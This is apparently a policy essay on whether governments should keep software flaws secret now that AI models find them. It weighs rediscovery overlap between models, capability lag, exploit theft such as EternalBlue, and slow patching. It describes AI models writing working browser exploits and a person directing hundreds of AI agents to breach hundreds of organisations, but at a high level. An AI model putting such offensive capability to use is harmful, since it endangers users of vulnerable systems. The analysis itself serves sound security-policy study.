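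The average overlap is also misleading. In this example, B has found half of A's easy flaws but only 7% of its hard ones, so an agency that assumed a 20% risk for every flaw would underestimate the risk for the easy ones and overestimate it for the hard ones. If the models instead searched different parts of the program, they would share fewer flaws than chance predicts, which would make the pool look too large rather than too small.

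Galea Curmi and Wilde's results show how large the error can be. Applying the formula to each model's two runs gives these estimates for a program known to contain at least 265 flaws:

| Model | First run | Second run | In both runs | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 127 | 115 | 82 | 178 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105 | 106 | 81 | 137 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 83 | 57 | 121 |
| Opus 5 | 67 | 86 | 48 | 120 |
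| Gemma-4-31B | 19 | 23 | 19 | 23 |

Even the best estimate is about a third too low. Gemma, a small model from Google, found 19 flaws in its first run and the same 19 plus only four more in its second, so the formula implies that it had found everything, but it had missed more than 240. A vendor that searched twice with one model and got almost the same list could easily think its product had few flaws left. An agency could likewise underestimate how many flaws were left for its rivals to find.

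### Whether knowledge of a flaw is still scarce

Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the security team for Google's Go programming language, argued in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that the old reasons for handling reports of flaws with special care have gone. Researchers who reported a flaw privately used to give developers insight they lacked, and secrecy while they prepared a patch. Now both developers and attackers can get that insight by running a model, and keeping a report secret does little good if attackers can find the flaw that way. In Valsorda's view, the hard part for both sides is working out which of the many reported flaws are real.

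Valsorda was writing for developers, but the argument is a serious problem for NOBUS. If models find "more or less the same bugs for everyone", hiding a flaw from its vendor mostly delays the patch.

Developers' experience offers some support for the idea that different AI models find the same flaws. Colin Percival, who leads FreeBSD's release engineering, says AI found the flaws behind six of the eight security advisories that the project published in April 2026. Mozilla noticed a sharp rise in reports from outsiders. Valsorda mentions that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. But a large number of reports could all describe different flaws, and neither Mozilla nor Valsorda says how many were duplicates.

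FreeBSD is also evidence against Valsorda's view. Fort, in *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, lists three flaws that AISLE reported that spring and three that Anthropic reported. None was on both lists, even though Anthropic had studied FreeBSD closely. But six flaws are too few to prove much. If Anthropic had a 20% chance of finding each of the three flaws AISLE reported, it would still have missed all of them about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

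Public credits also leave out flaws that a company has found but not yet announced. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that more than 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic could have known about some of the flaws AISLE found. Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, concedes that both companies may have found flaws they haven't announced. The same caution applies to AISLE's September announcement of six flaws in curl, which AISLE said came after OpenAI and Anthropic had found none.

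Ondrej Vlcek, also writing for AISLE, asked in July why people were paying more than ever for exploits if finding flaws had become cheap. Prices could rise even if flaws are not scarce. Buyers may be paying for reliable exploits, which are harder to produce than a list of flaws. Exploits may also stop working sooner when vendors find and repair more flaws, so buyers have to replace them more often.

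Valsorda's claim seems right for flaws that most models find, but too broad for the rest. All ten small models missed 11 of the flaws, which suggests that insight into subtle C code is still scarce, at least for anyone using cheap models.

### How far behind a rival's model is

A flaw that only the best model can find stays exclusive only until other models catch up, a delay called the capability lag. Soon after the Mythos announcement, *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones. It therefore projected that they would match Opus 4.6 by September 2026 and Mythos by November or sooner.

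The seven-month estimate is for general ability, and the lag in finding flaws may be shorter. By October, several Chinese models were finding more flaws than Opus 4.6 in Galea Curmi and Wilde's test. Opus 4.6 averaged 65 per run, compared with 83 for Kimi K3, 96 for Qwen 3.8 and 121 for GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 also beat every American model in the test, including Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6.

On this task at least, the September forecast came true. The test did not include Mythos, so it can't show whether the November forecast is right. The comparison is also imperfect. The models used different supporting software, and 15% of GLM-5.3's reported flaws failed the later checks, compared with about 6% for the GPT-5.6 version with the fewest failures.

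American companies caught up with each other faster. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, and by 15 May Schneier's newsletter had reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was as good at finding flaws. The UK government's AI Security Institute compared the two models on other hacking skills in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The institute's six longest tasks would each take a human expert at least eight hours. Mythos solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did so on the sixth once the institute lifted a limit on how much text the model could process. Mythos completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three.

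These scores show that the models have similar ability, but two equally good models could still find quite different flaws. A rival usually needs comparable ability to find the hardest flaws, though, so the lag gives an agency some idea of how long it has before a rival could find them.

AISI also estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks a leading model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model seven months behind could complete tasks about a third as long. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, so the difference may be greater.

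Other forecasts of the lag vary widely. Valsorda guessed in a footnote that open-weight models would catch up in one to three months. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) expected models as capable as Mythos to become widely available six to twelve months after May 2026.

Most of these estimates are shorter than the year the American review board can wait before it reconsiders a flaw it has kept. If the board had decided in April 2026 to keep a flaw because only Mythos could find it, Chinese models would be able to find it by November under IAPS's forecast, five months before the first yearly review. The warning time could be even shorter, because every estimate depends on models that outsiders can test. Anthropic and OpenAI use unreleased models in their own research, and Chinese developers may well do the same.

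### Finding a flaw and building an exploit

A rival that finds a flaw still has to turn it into a working attack, and in spring 2026 far fewer models could do this than could find flaws. Cheng and colleagues report a test, developed at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, that used 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Researchers gave each model the flawed code and the patch, and asked it to write a working exploit.

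Every model could trigger the flaws. When the models used the same supporting software, only Mythos could also use the flaws to run code of its choice, which it did for 21 of the 41. One other model did this for two flaws, using private supporting software. Anthropic tested its own models, but the test's designers checked the results.

The difference was just as large on Firefox. Carlini and colleagues had Opus 4.6 and Mythos try to exploit flaws that Opus had found in the browser's JavaScript engine. Opus succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos succeeded 181 times. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 two months before it announced Mythos, so a flaw that is protected by being hard to exploit can lose that protection within one generation of models.

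Mythos found 180 high-severity flaws in Firefox, but Mozilla points out that one serious flaw is rarely enough to take over the browser. Firefox runs web pages in a sandbox, a walled-off area with little access to the rest of the computer, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get out. Mozilla also generally doesn't build exploits to check which flaws an attacker could use, so the figure of 180 doesn't measure how many ways a spy could break in.

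When an agency's exploit relies on several flaws, another party is less likely to find all of them but more likely to find at least one. Suppose the exploit relies on three, and the other party's model has an independent 20% chance of finding each. The chance that it finds all three, which it would need for the same exploit, is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than 1%. The chance that it finds at least one is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 49%. With one shared flaw, Mozilla can break the agency's exploit by patching it, and a foreign intelligence service can combine it with other flaws it has found.

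### Secret finds that nobody has compared

No public study has measured how often rival states' private searches find the same flaws, and the states have no reason to share what they find. Comparisons between commercial models are only a stand-in. They probably overstate the overlap when they give every model the same files and instructions. The real overlap may be higher than they suggest for an agency with expert staff, several models and enough money to repeat its searches many times.

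An American agency could still test a flaw it holds by downloading a Chinese open-weight model, running it many times on the relevant product on an isolated machine, and checking whether it finds the flaw. If it does, the agency can no longer argue that nobody else is likely to find it. Not finding it would be weaker evidence, because a rival may have a better model or better tools. AISLE's own AI system found the 11 flaws that all ten small models missed.

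## How rivals obtain a secret flaw without finding it themselves

A rival whose AI models miss a flaw can still obtain it by stealing it, buying it from a thief, recording an attack that uses it, or ordering a company to report it. Studies of how often two searches find the same flaw don't measure these risks.

In August 2016, after a collection of NSA hacking tools appeared online, security researcher Nicholas Weaver said that decisions about keeping flaws secret had generally been based on the chance that someone else would discover them independently. He asked how the calculation changes when thieves might take the NSA's tools without the agency noticing (Lemos, 2016, *Should the NSA Reveal Leaked Exploits?*).

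### The Shadow Brokers and EternalBlue

The tools came from a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers. On 13 August 2016 it announced on Twitter that it would auction them. It gave away some samples, published more than 250 megabytes of encrypted files, and asked for a million bitcoin, then worth about $580 million, to unlock the rest. The group said it had taken the tools from the Equation Group, a hacking team that most researchers believe is part of the NSA. A passcode in the samples matched one in the documents Edward Snowden had leaked, which is good evidence that the tools were genuine.

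The samples included fifteen exploits, several for apparently unknown flaws in security products that American companies use widely. Healey noted that they all dated from 2013, so somebody other than the NSA may have had them for up to three years before the public found out. He thought the agency should almost certainly have told the vendors, including Cisco. His best defence for keeping the Cisco flaw secret was that the NSA might have been watching for signs that others knew about it, and could have warned Cisco if it saw any.

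The Shadow Brokers released a bundle of NSA tools on 14 April 2017, according to CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team for the European Union's institutions. The most damaging was EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post story carried by the Daily Herald, reported that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years. One former employee said using it was "like fishing with dynamite", and another called the intelligence it produced "unreal".

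NSA staff knew the exploit was dangerous, and some officials discussed telling Microsoft about the flaw. In the early years, when the exploit tended to crash the computers it attacked, a senior supervisor had to approve each target. One former employee said that if a target had noticed the exploit and turned it on the United States, "the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable".

The NSA warned Microsoft only after learning of the theft. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* dates the patch to 14 March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue but seven months after they first advertised their collection. The Post did not date the NSA's warning, so its account does not show how much of those seven months the agency spent deciding and how much Microsoft spent writing the patch.

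Bruce Schneier pointed out in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* that it is also unclear whether other departments ever reviewed the flaw. If the NSA had used the flaw for more than five years, it must have had it by about the start of 2012. The 2010 policy was in force then, but it did not require yearly reviews, and a former official said it was dormant. So the Treasury and Homeland Security may never have had a chance to object.

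On 12 May 2017, WannaCry began spreading around the world. Criminals used this software to encrypt people's files and demand payment to restore them. Its makers had combined EternalBlue with code that spread it from one computer to the next. SC Magazine reported more than 300,000 infected computers, and Central Florida Public Media's *WannaCry Ransomware* (2017) reported infections in more than 150 countries. The attack disrupted British hospitals, Russia's Interior Ministry and Brazilian tax offices.

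NotPetya, a destructive attack that also used EternalBlue, followed in June. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the damage from each attack at billions of dollars. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) attributes WannaCry to North Korea and links NotPetya to Russia. Two of America's adversaries therefore used an American exploit without having to find the flaw or write the code to exploit it.

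The NSA's decision to keep the flaw was only one cause of the damage. WannaCry came two months after the patch and spread through computers whose owners had not installed it. But if the NSA had disclosed the flaw in 2012, those owners would have had five years to update or replace their machines. The leak was also worse than an ordinary disclosure because it gave attackers a finished exploit, while an attacker who learns of a flaw from a patch still has to work out how to use it.

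Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the theft to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the American military. Stolen exploits are harder to deal with than stolen missiles because a thief can copy an exploit and leave the original in place, so nothing appears to be missing. The former officials said the published tools were identical to ones taken by Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had allegedly removed almost all of the agency's library of such tools. The Post could not establish how the Shadow Brokers had obtained their copies.

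### Adding theft to the calculation

Suppose a flaw has a yearly chance r of rediscovery, and a thief has a yearly chance s of copying the agency's whole collection. If the two are independent, the chance that the flaw stays exclusive for t years is

((1 − r) × (1 − s))^t.

With RAND's lowest figure for r, 5.7%, rediscovery alone gives about a 25% chance of losing exclusivity within five years. If s is 5%, which means one such theft every twenty years on average, the chance rises to about 42%.

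The 5% is a guess and may be too low. Microsoft's 2017 statement also mentions a leak of flaws the CIA had kept secret, so two American agencies lost control of such flaws within about a year.

If an agency holds 50 flaws and has a 5% chance each year of having them all stolen, it loses an average of 2.5 flaws a year to theft, close to the 2.9 it would expect to lose to rediscovery at RAND's rate. But a theft would expose all 50 at once, including obscure flaws that nobody else would have found for decades. An agency can protect itself against theft by keeping fewer flaws and securing them better, but not by keeping only those that are hard to find.

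Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA until 2014, said after WannaCry that the agency had to do a better job of protecting its tools. Most of the officials the Post interviewed agreed. Better security at the NSA would not have protected every exploit that American agencies use, though, because some come from private companies.

### A contractor's manager and a Russian broker

Trenchant, part of the American defence company L3Harris, makes exploits. Its former general manager, Peter Williams, admitted stealing eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker. Trenchant was supposed to sell them only to the American government and selected allies, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

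Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer* describes how Williams got the code out of Trenchant. The company kept its sensitive code on a network not connected to the internet. Williams, who was authorized to use that network, copied the code onto a portable drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney. He then moved it to his own computer, removed anything that identified him or Trenchant, and sent it to the broker, Operation Zero.

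Williams signed his contracts "John Taylor". The first, in 2022, was worth about $240,000, and in one from December 2023 Operation Zero promised him $2 million. Some of the broker's payments depended on the exploit continuing to work, and in one case Williams agreed to provide support for $10,000 a month. Operation Zero was therefore buying both the code and help to keep it working after vendors changed their software.

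Trenchant learned in October 2024 that some of its tools had reached a foreign broker. It put Williams in charge of its investigation. The company fired one of his subordinates, who denies stealing anything. Williams kept selling, and signed his last contract in June 2025, days before a meeting with the FBI about the theft.

About two and a half years passed between his first contract and Trenchant's discovery. If an American agency had been keeping one of those flaws under the 2017 charter, the review board could have renewed that decision twice without knowing that a Russian broker had the flaw. The board might not have reviewed the flaw at all, since the charter allows exemptions for flaws that come with secrecy agreements.

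The Treasury says the broker Operation Zero resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians, but he still sold them more.

Nobody has published which products the tools attacked, so outsiders can't judge the harm. Prosecutors said the tools could have opened millions of devices worldwide. Williams's lawyer replied that they were commercial products, not classified government tools, and that Williams had chosen those he thought least likely to cause harm. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to seven years and three months in prison. Zero Day reports that she later ordered him to pay the companies $10 million, on top of $1.3 million he already owed. Prosecutors had sought $35 million. These sums relate to the companies'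 losses, so they reveal little about the harm to anyone whose device the buyers attacked.

### An iPhone toolkit of uncertain origin

In March 2026 Google and the security company iVerify described Coruna, a collection of 23 exploits for iPhones running software released between 2019 and 2023. Three groups had used it within a year. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) reports that a customer of a surveillance company was using parts of it in February 2025. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group used it against visitors to Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year criminals operating from China were using it to steal cryptocurrency through fake financial websites.

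The kit may have begun as an American government tool, but nobody has proved it. Rocky Cole, a co-founder of iVerify, called an American origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet", according to Nextgov. The evidence is circumstantial. The developers wrote detailed notes in native-level English, and the code looks like expensive professional work. Google did not name a government as the author.

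A link to an older spying campaign, Operation Triangulation, adds a little evidence about who made Coruna. The Russian security company Kaspersky found that campaign in 2023 when its own employees' iPhones were attacked. After analysing Coruna's code, Kaspersky (2026) concluded that the same author had written central parts of both Coruna and the Triangulation kit, but it named no country. Russian officials have blamed the NSA for Triangulation, and if they were right, Coruna would probably be American too. But they have an obvious interest in blaming the NSA, and Kaspersky's finding doesn't establish who made either kit.

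How Coruna moved from one group to the next is also unknown. Google thought its spread pointed to an active market in "second hand" exploits. Theft, a dishonest seller or resale by a customer could each explain part of the route.

Apple had fixed the flaws before the criminals used the kit, so their victims were people with old software. That limits what Coruna can show about keeping zero-days. But the criminals also got well-tested techniques, which Google warned they can combine with newer flaws. Researchers found a second iPhone kit, Darksword, on the same servers later that month, according to Claims Journal's *Researchers Uncover iPhone Spyware Capable of Penetrating Millions of Devices* (2026).

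Both families of tools were still spreading in November. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) connected more than 480 web domains to an operation that bought online advertisements to deliver the tools and targeted people in over 47 countries. AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (2026) cites a security report in which most of the iPhone spyware detected came from criminal attacks. Regardless of who built Coruna, criminals who attack anyone obtained tools made for spying on a few people.

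### Capturing an exploit when somebody uses it

To use an exploit, an agency usually has to send it to one of the target's computers. If the target records the traffic or finds the code afterwards, its engineers can study the attack and build their own version, and the agency may never find out.

In 2019 the American security company Symantec reported an apparent example. A Chinese group that it calls Buckeye had used Equation Group tools by March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers released them. Other researchers connect Buckeye to China's Ministry of State Security, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak*. Symantec's *Buckeye* found that the group's versions of the tools differed from the leaked ones, which suggests it had another source. Buckeye had also combined the tools with an exploit for a Windows flaw that Microsoft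 did not learn about until Symantec reported it in September 2018.

Symantec thought Buckeye might have captured the code when the NSA attacked Buckeye's computers. It considered it less likely that the group had got into a poorly protected NSA server or that an insider had leaked the tools (The Hacker News, 2019). Symantec was less cautious in its press release, reproduced in Scoop's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*, where it called this the first case it had seen of a group recovering unknown exploits used against it and using them on others. The evidence better supports CERT-EU's summary that nobody knows how Buckeye got the tool.

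The security company Check Point described a similar case in *The Story of Jian* (2021). Another Chinese group, APT31, had an exploit for a Windows flaw that Microsoft patched in March 2017. Check Point compared the exploit with the Shadow Brokers' files and concluded that APT31 had copied it from a 2013 Equation Group exploit. Researchers had previously assumed it was APT31's own work. The copy, which Check Point named Jian, dated from 2014, and APT31 had used it since at least 2015.

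The American defence company Lockheed Martin had reported the attack to Microsoft, so APT31 may well have used the NSA's exploit against an American target. Check Point could not tell how the group got it. APT31 might have captured it during an NSA attack on a Chinese network, seen it on a third party's network that both sides were watching, or broken into equipment the NSA used for attacks. In each case, the NSA had exclusive use of the exploit for only about a year.

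Capturing an exploit does not always give a rival a new weapon. Kaspersky noticed Operation Triangulation while monitoring its own office Wi-Fi and reported the flaws to Apple, which patched them. Coruna later included exploits for two of the same flaws, but Kaspersky's analysis suggests that they came from the original author's code, not from somebody copying the captured attack. A foreign intelligence service that made the same discovery would face its own equities decision about whether to report the flaws to protect its own phones or keep quiet and use them.

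The risk that a target captures an exploit grows with every use. If each target has a 1% chance of capturing it, the chance that at least one of 20 targets does is about 18% (1 − 0.99^20), and with 100 targets it is about 63%. An agency can protect an exploit by using it rarely, but then it gets less intelligence. The agency also learns most from attacking skilled foreign services, which are the targets most likely to notice the attack.

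A rival that captures an attack cannot always reuse it. If the attack exploits weak encryption, the rival still needs the supercomputer or secret key behind it, unless it can replace the key, as the intruder at Juniper did. Reusing an ordinary zero-day requires neither, and AI models may shorten the work of rebuilding a captured exploit.

### China's reporting rules

China can also collect flaws by law. In July 2021, three Chinese agencies issued rules that require companies supplying network products in China to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. The rules took effect that September. They also encourage independent researchers to report flaws to the ministry, restrict what researchers can publish before a patch is ready, and forbid them to give unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's maker.

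Governments can have defensive reasons for such a rule. A ministry that hears early about a flaw in a router can warn power companies and hospitals to protect themselves. But China's spies may see the same reports.

The ministry shares the reports with China's national computer emergency team, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, according to *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Microsoft had argued in its *Digital Defense Report 2022* that Chinese groups' growing use of zero-days probably reflected the first full year of the rules.

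This is good evidence that the security ministry can get the reports, but weaker evidence about what it does with them. The increase Microsoft saw might have other causes, such as more skilled Chinese hackers or better detection. Neither source traced a particular flaw from a company's mandatory report to a Chinese attack.

A compulsory report is also less useful to spies than a stolen zero-day. The vendor already knows about the flaw and is probably working on a patch, so the spies may have only weeks to use it, though they could still do a lot in that time. After the patch is released, their head start on building an exploit would help against anyone slow to update. American agencies can exploit such flaws too, since the charter lets them use a flaw without review once the vendor knows about it, but no comparable law makes vendors tell them.

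The Chinese government has pressed companies to report flaws to it. In December 2021, Chinese media said the industry ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. One of the company's engineers had found Log4Shell, a serious flaw in software that runs on servers worldwide, and Alibaba had told the software's maintainers but had not promptly told the ministry.

The rules also complicate American disclosure, because they cover foreign companies that supply products in China. If the NSA told such a company about a flaw and the company obeyed the rules, the Chinese government could have the details within two days, long before users had a patch. The review board would have to count that as a drawback of disclosure, though probably a brief one. Keeping the flaw secret avoids it but leaves everybody exposed to a rival that already has the flaw.

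### Does disclosure disarm one side or both?

Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, told the Post after WannaCry that disclosing every flaw would amount to "unilateral disarmament". Rob Joyce later made the same argument, that the United States loses tools if it reports the flaws it finds, while China and Russia can keep theirs. China's reporting rules strengthen the argument, because they may give Chinese spies a supply of flaws that American agencies do not have.

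Patching a flaw also takes it away from any rival that holds it. How much the rival loses depends on how many flaws the two sides share. Suppose the United States and China each hold 50 flaws, ten of which are the same. If the Americans disclose all 50, they lose 50 tools and China loses ten. China still has the other 40, which the Americans never knew about. Ledgett was right to call it "nonsense" that everything would be fine if the NSA disclosed everything it found.

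But this example does not support keeping all 50. The ten shared flaws give China a way into American computers, and disclosing them closes it. If the American board could identify those ten, it could take away a fifth of China's collection and give up only a fifth of its own. The board can't see China's list, but a flaw is more likely to be shared if several AI models find it easily, if the NSA has used it against many capable targets, or if it was in a collection that a thief may have copied.

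Theft and capture therefore make the reply stronger than rediscovery rates suggest, since both give rivals access to flaws the United States has kept secret. They also weaken the reciprocity argument itself, which assumes that only the United States will use the flaws it keeps. APT31 had apparently been using one of the NSA's flaws for at least two years before Microsoft patched it.

Microsoft proposed removing the imbalance with a treaty, a "Digital Geneva Convention" that would require all governments to report flaws to vendors instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them. Compliance would be very hard to verify, because an inspector can't count files that a government denies having. A country that didn't trust its rivals to comply would still have Ledgett's reason to keep some flaws, but that reason applies mainly to flaws its rivals probably lack.

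### New collections for thieves to steal

AI developers now hold large collections of secret flaws, as intelligence agencies do. Anthropic had a long list of unpatched flaws when it announced Mythos in April 2026. Any developer whose model finds flaws faster than vendors can repair them will build up a similar list, even if it intends to disclose every flaw.

An AI developer's list of unpatched flaws could be worth more to a thief than the model that found them. The developer has already paid for the search and discarded many of the false alarms, and it may have written code that exploits the flaws. Anthropic published only cryptographic hashes for many unpatched flaws, which hides the details from the public, but the details must still be stored on a computer somewhere. An insider like Williams at an AI company would have many flaws to sell.

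The Chinese government might be able to get the list of flaws that Zhipu's model found without stealing it. China's rules encourage researchers to report flaws to the government, and the Alibaba case suggests that a large Chinese company would be unwise to refuse. No public evidence shows that Zhipu's findings have reached Chinese spies.

Governments and companies are also building central systems to handle these reports. The American government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse, which checks AI-found flaws and helps get them patched, takes in reports through VINCE, a database at Carnegie Mellon University. Cybersecurity Dive expects criminals and foreign governments to try hard to break into it. Katie Moussouris told the site that collecting so many unpatched flaws would create "a juicy target". An attacker could get them all in one place instead of breaking into more than a thousand software projects.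 IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation, and the security company Chainguard have started similar projects.

VINCE may hold only a small share of the flaws. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, expects most people to keep reporting to the software's maintainers first. A clearinghouse should also hold each flaw only until it is patched, whereas the NSA kept EternalBlue for years. The danger depends on how long each flaw waits for a patch. If a clearinghouse receives 100 real flaws a week and vendors take 12 weeks to patch each one, it will hold about 1,200 unpatched flaws at any time, compared with about 400 if vendors take four weeks. Moussouris warned that reports could wait weeks or months before anyone looks at them, because the team behind VINCE has too few analysts for a programme of this size.

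## What disclosing a flaw achieves when patches are slow and flaws are many

Telling a vendor about a flaw does not protect anyone until somebody checks the report, writes a patch and releases it, and the owners of the affected machines install it. *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) reports that the security executives Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos warned in March 2026 that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them. An American agency that discloses a flaw may therefore be adding it to a long queue of flaws waiting to be fixed.

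### Where a report gets stuck

The delay can start before the vendor hears about a flaw. WeLiveSecurity, the blog of the security company ESET, describes a team that found about 300 flaws with older GPT models. The team found about 600 after copying some of Mythos's working methods, and about 1,000 after training the models on known flaws. By then it could not keep up with reporting them, because each report needed detailed research and a proposed fix.

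The vendor then has to triage the reports, working out which are real and which are urgent. The British government spent £13,000 on model fees in a series of AI hackathons and found more than 400 flaws, at most about £32 each. But the AI agents produced possible flaws faster than people could check them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*.

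Better reports don't necessarily make maintainers' work easier, because a real flaw needs a repair, while a nonsensical report can be thrown away in a minute. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, told Michigan Public (2026) that almost all the bad reports had gone. He estimated that about one report in ten now describes a security flaw, and most of the others describe real bugs of some other kind. In the first three months of 2026, his team fixed more security flaws than in either of the previous two years.

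Few of the flaws that AI finds have become public so far. VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, examined Anthropic's Project Glasswing in its report on the first half of 2026. Of the more than 23,000 findings Anthropic had reported, only 126 (about 0.5%) had led to entries in the public catalogue of flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

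That share does not measure how many flaws have been fixed, since a maintainer can fix a flaw without anyone adding it to the catalogue. Some of the findings could also be minor. But Glasswing is only one company's programme, and nobody knows how many of its unpublished findings a foreign intelligence service has also discovered.

Even a finished patch may take weeks to reach users. The Linux developers fixed a flaw nicknamed copy.fail in the main Linux code on 1 April 2026. The security company Theori disclosed it on 29 April, with an exploit that ran unchanged on most popular versions of Linux. Distributors of those versions were still sending out the fix, according to an analysis on Schneier on Security. For four weeks, anyone who understood the change could have attacked users who had no update to install.

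Computer owners have their own backlog of patches to install. In July 2026 Microsoft released fixes for 622 flaws in one monthly update, three times its previous record of 206, set in June. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws that Mythos had found. They also list outages in one week of November at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA, which suggest that hurried patches were breaking systems. A hospital therefore has good reason to test each update before installing it, but it stays vulnerable while it tests.

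Some owners never install the patch. In September 2025 Rob Joyce, who had defended keeping some flaws secret when he worked at the White House, warned that finding flaws was only part of the problem. TechCentral.ie's *Former US cyber official says AI-powered vulnerability detection will make things worse* (2025) reports his view that poorly maintained software would become the biggest risk. Schneier on Security's *More on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* quotes Richard Ledgett as saying after WannaCry that customers should budget for upgrades from the start, and find other protection where they can't upgrade.

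Disclosure protects a machine only if maintainers fix the flaw and the owner installs the patch, so the losses at the two steps multiply. Suppose maintainers fix 60% of reported flaws within three months, and 70% of owners install each patch within another month. After four months, the average reported flaw is closed on only 42% of machines (0.6 × 0.7).

### Working back from a patch to the flaw

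Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. They compare the old code with the new, find the lines that changed, and ask what could go wrong without the change. The Heartbleed patch, for example, added a length check, so anyone who read it could see that the old version lacked one.

Most patches are harder to read. Vendors often release many changes together, and users of closed software receive only the finished program, which an attacker has to translate back into readable code. This used to take a skilled person days or weeks, but AI models now do much of it. Bruce Schneier wrote on his blog, Schneier on Security (2026), that the time users have to install a patch "has shrunk to 'immediately'".

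An attack on print-management servers in August 2026 showed the effect. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes how one person directed a few hundred AI agents at two flaws that had been public for four days. The agents built a test system, wrote exploits, collected a list of targets and broke into the first one in under four hours. The next morning they got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools. The attacker used a cheap open-weight model, so restricting access to the best American models would not have prevented the attack.

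Ezra and Zhang were writing for an investment firm, but other observers saw similar speed. The security company ELLIO recorded mass exploitation of a web flaw nicknamed wp2shell less than 48 hours after the patch. Most of it was shallow. Of 241 internet addresses involved, 190 sent an attack, 33 went on to extract data or map the database, and only one tried to install a program to control the server.

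Attackers can sometimes find a flaw without seeing the patch. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy found that his AI agents could find a flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about", before the public fix was available. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) reports his conclusion that open-source projects need a new way to handle security problems. Even a vague warning such as "update your mail server next Tuesday" may now be enough to start a successful search.

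Disclosing a flaw can bring more attacks in the short run, even when it stops one already under way. In spring 2026, attackers quietly probed servers running cPanel, a program for managing websites, for 17 days before its maker disclosed a flaw. Then somebody published a working exploit, and rfxn, a server security site, reported a 72-hour surge in attacks. Owners who updated at once were better off than before the disclosure, because they shut out the earlier attackers too. Those who waited a week faced many more attackers.

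That is a stronger argument for preparing a disclosure carefully than for keeping a flaw secret. Somebody else may disclose the flaw, leak it or use it in a large attack at a worse time, and the rush to exploit it will then come anyway.

### What the exploitation figures miss

The attacks that make news come much sooner after a flaw is published than the typical attack does. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in VulnCheck's data, the median time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack using it fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, roughly as many as before.

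Attackers had used 23.43% of the exploited flaws on or before the day of publication, down from 28.93% in 2025. If AI were mainly helping attackers find zero-days, that share should have risen. The drop suggests that AI has so far helped them more after publication, but the evidence is weak because a zero-day used carefully in early 2026 might not be detected until 2027.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws credited to AI in that half-year, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the report, concluded that the models were more likely to help defenders than attackers for now. But the large AI searches had barely begun. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* reports that Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April and that Microsoft and OpenAI announced similar programmes in May. Attackers had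 only a few weeks to use a flaw published in June before the count ended.

The number of flaws published each year is also growing. Hendrix and Faler note that the 2026 count had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. If attackers keep exploiting the same share of flaws, they will exploit twice as many. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

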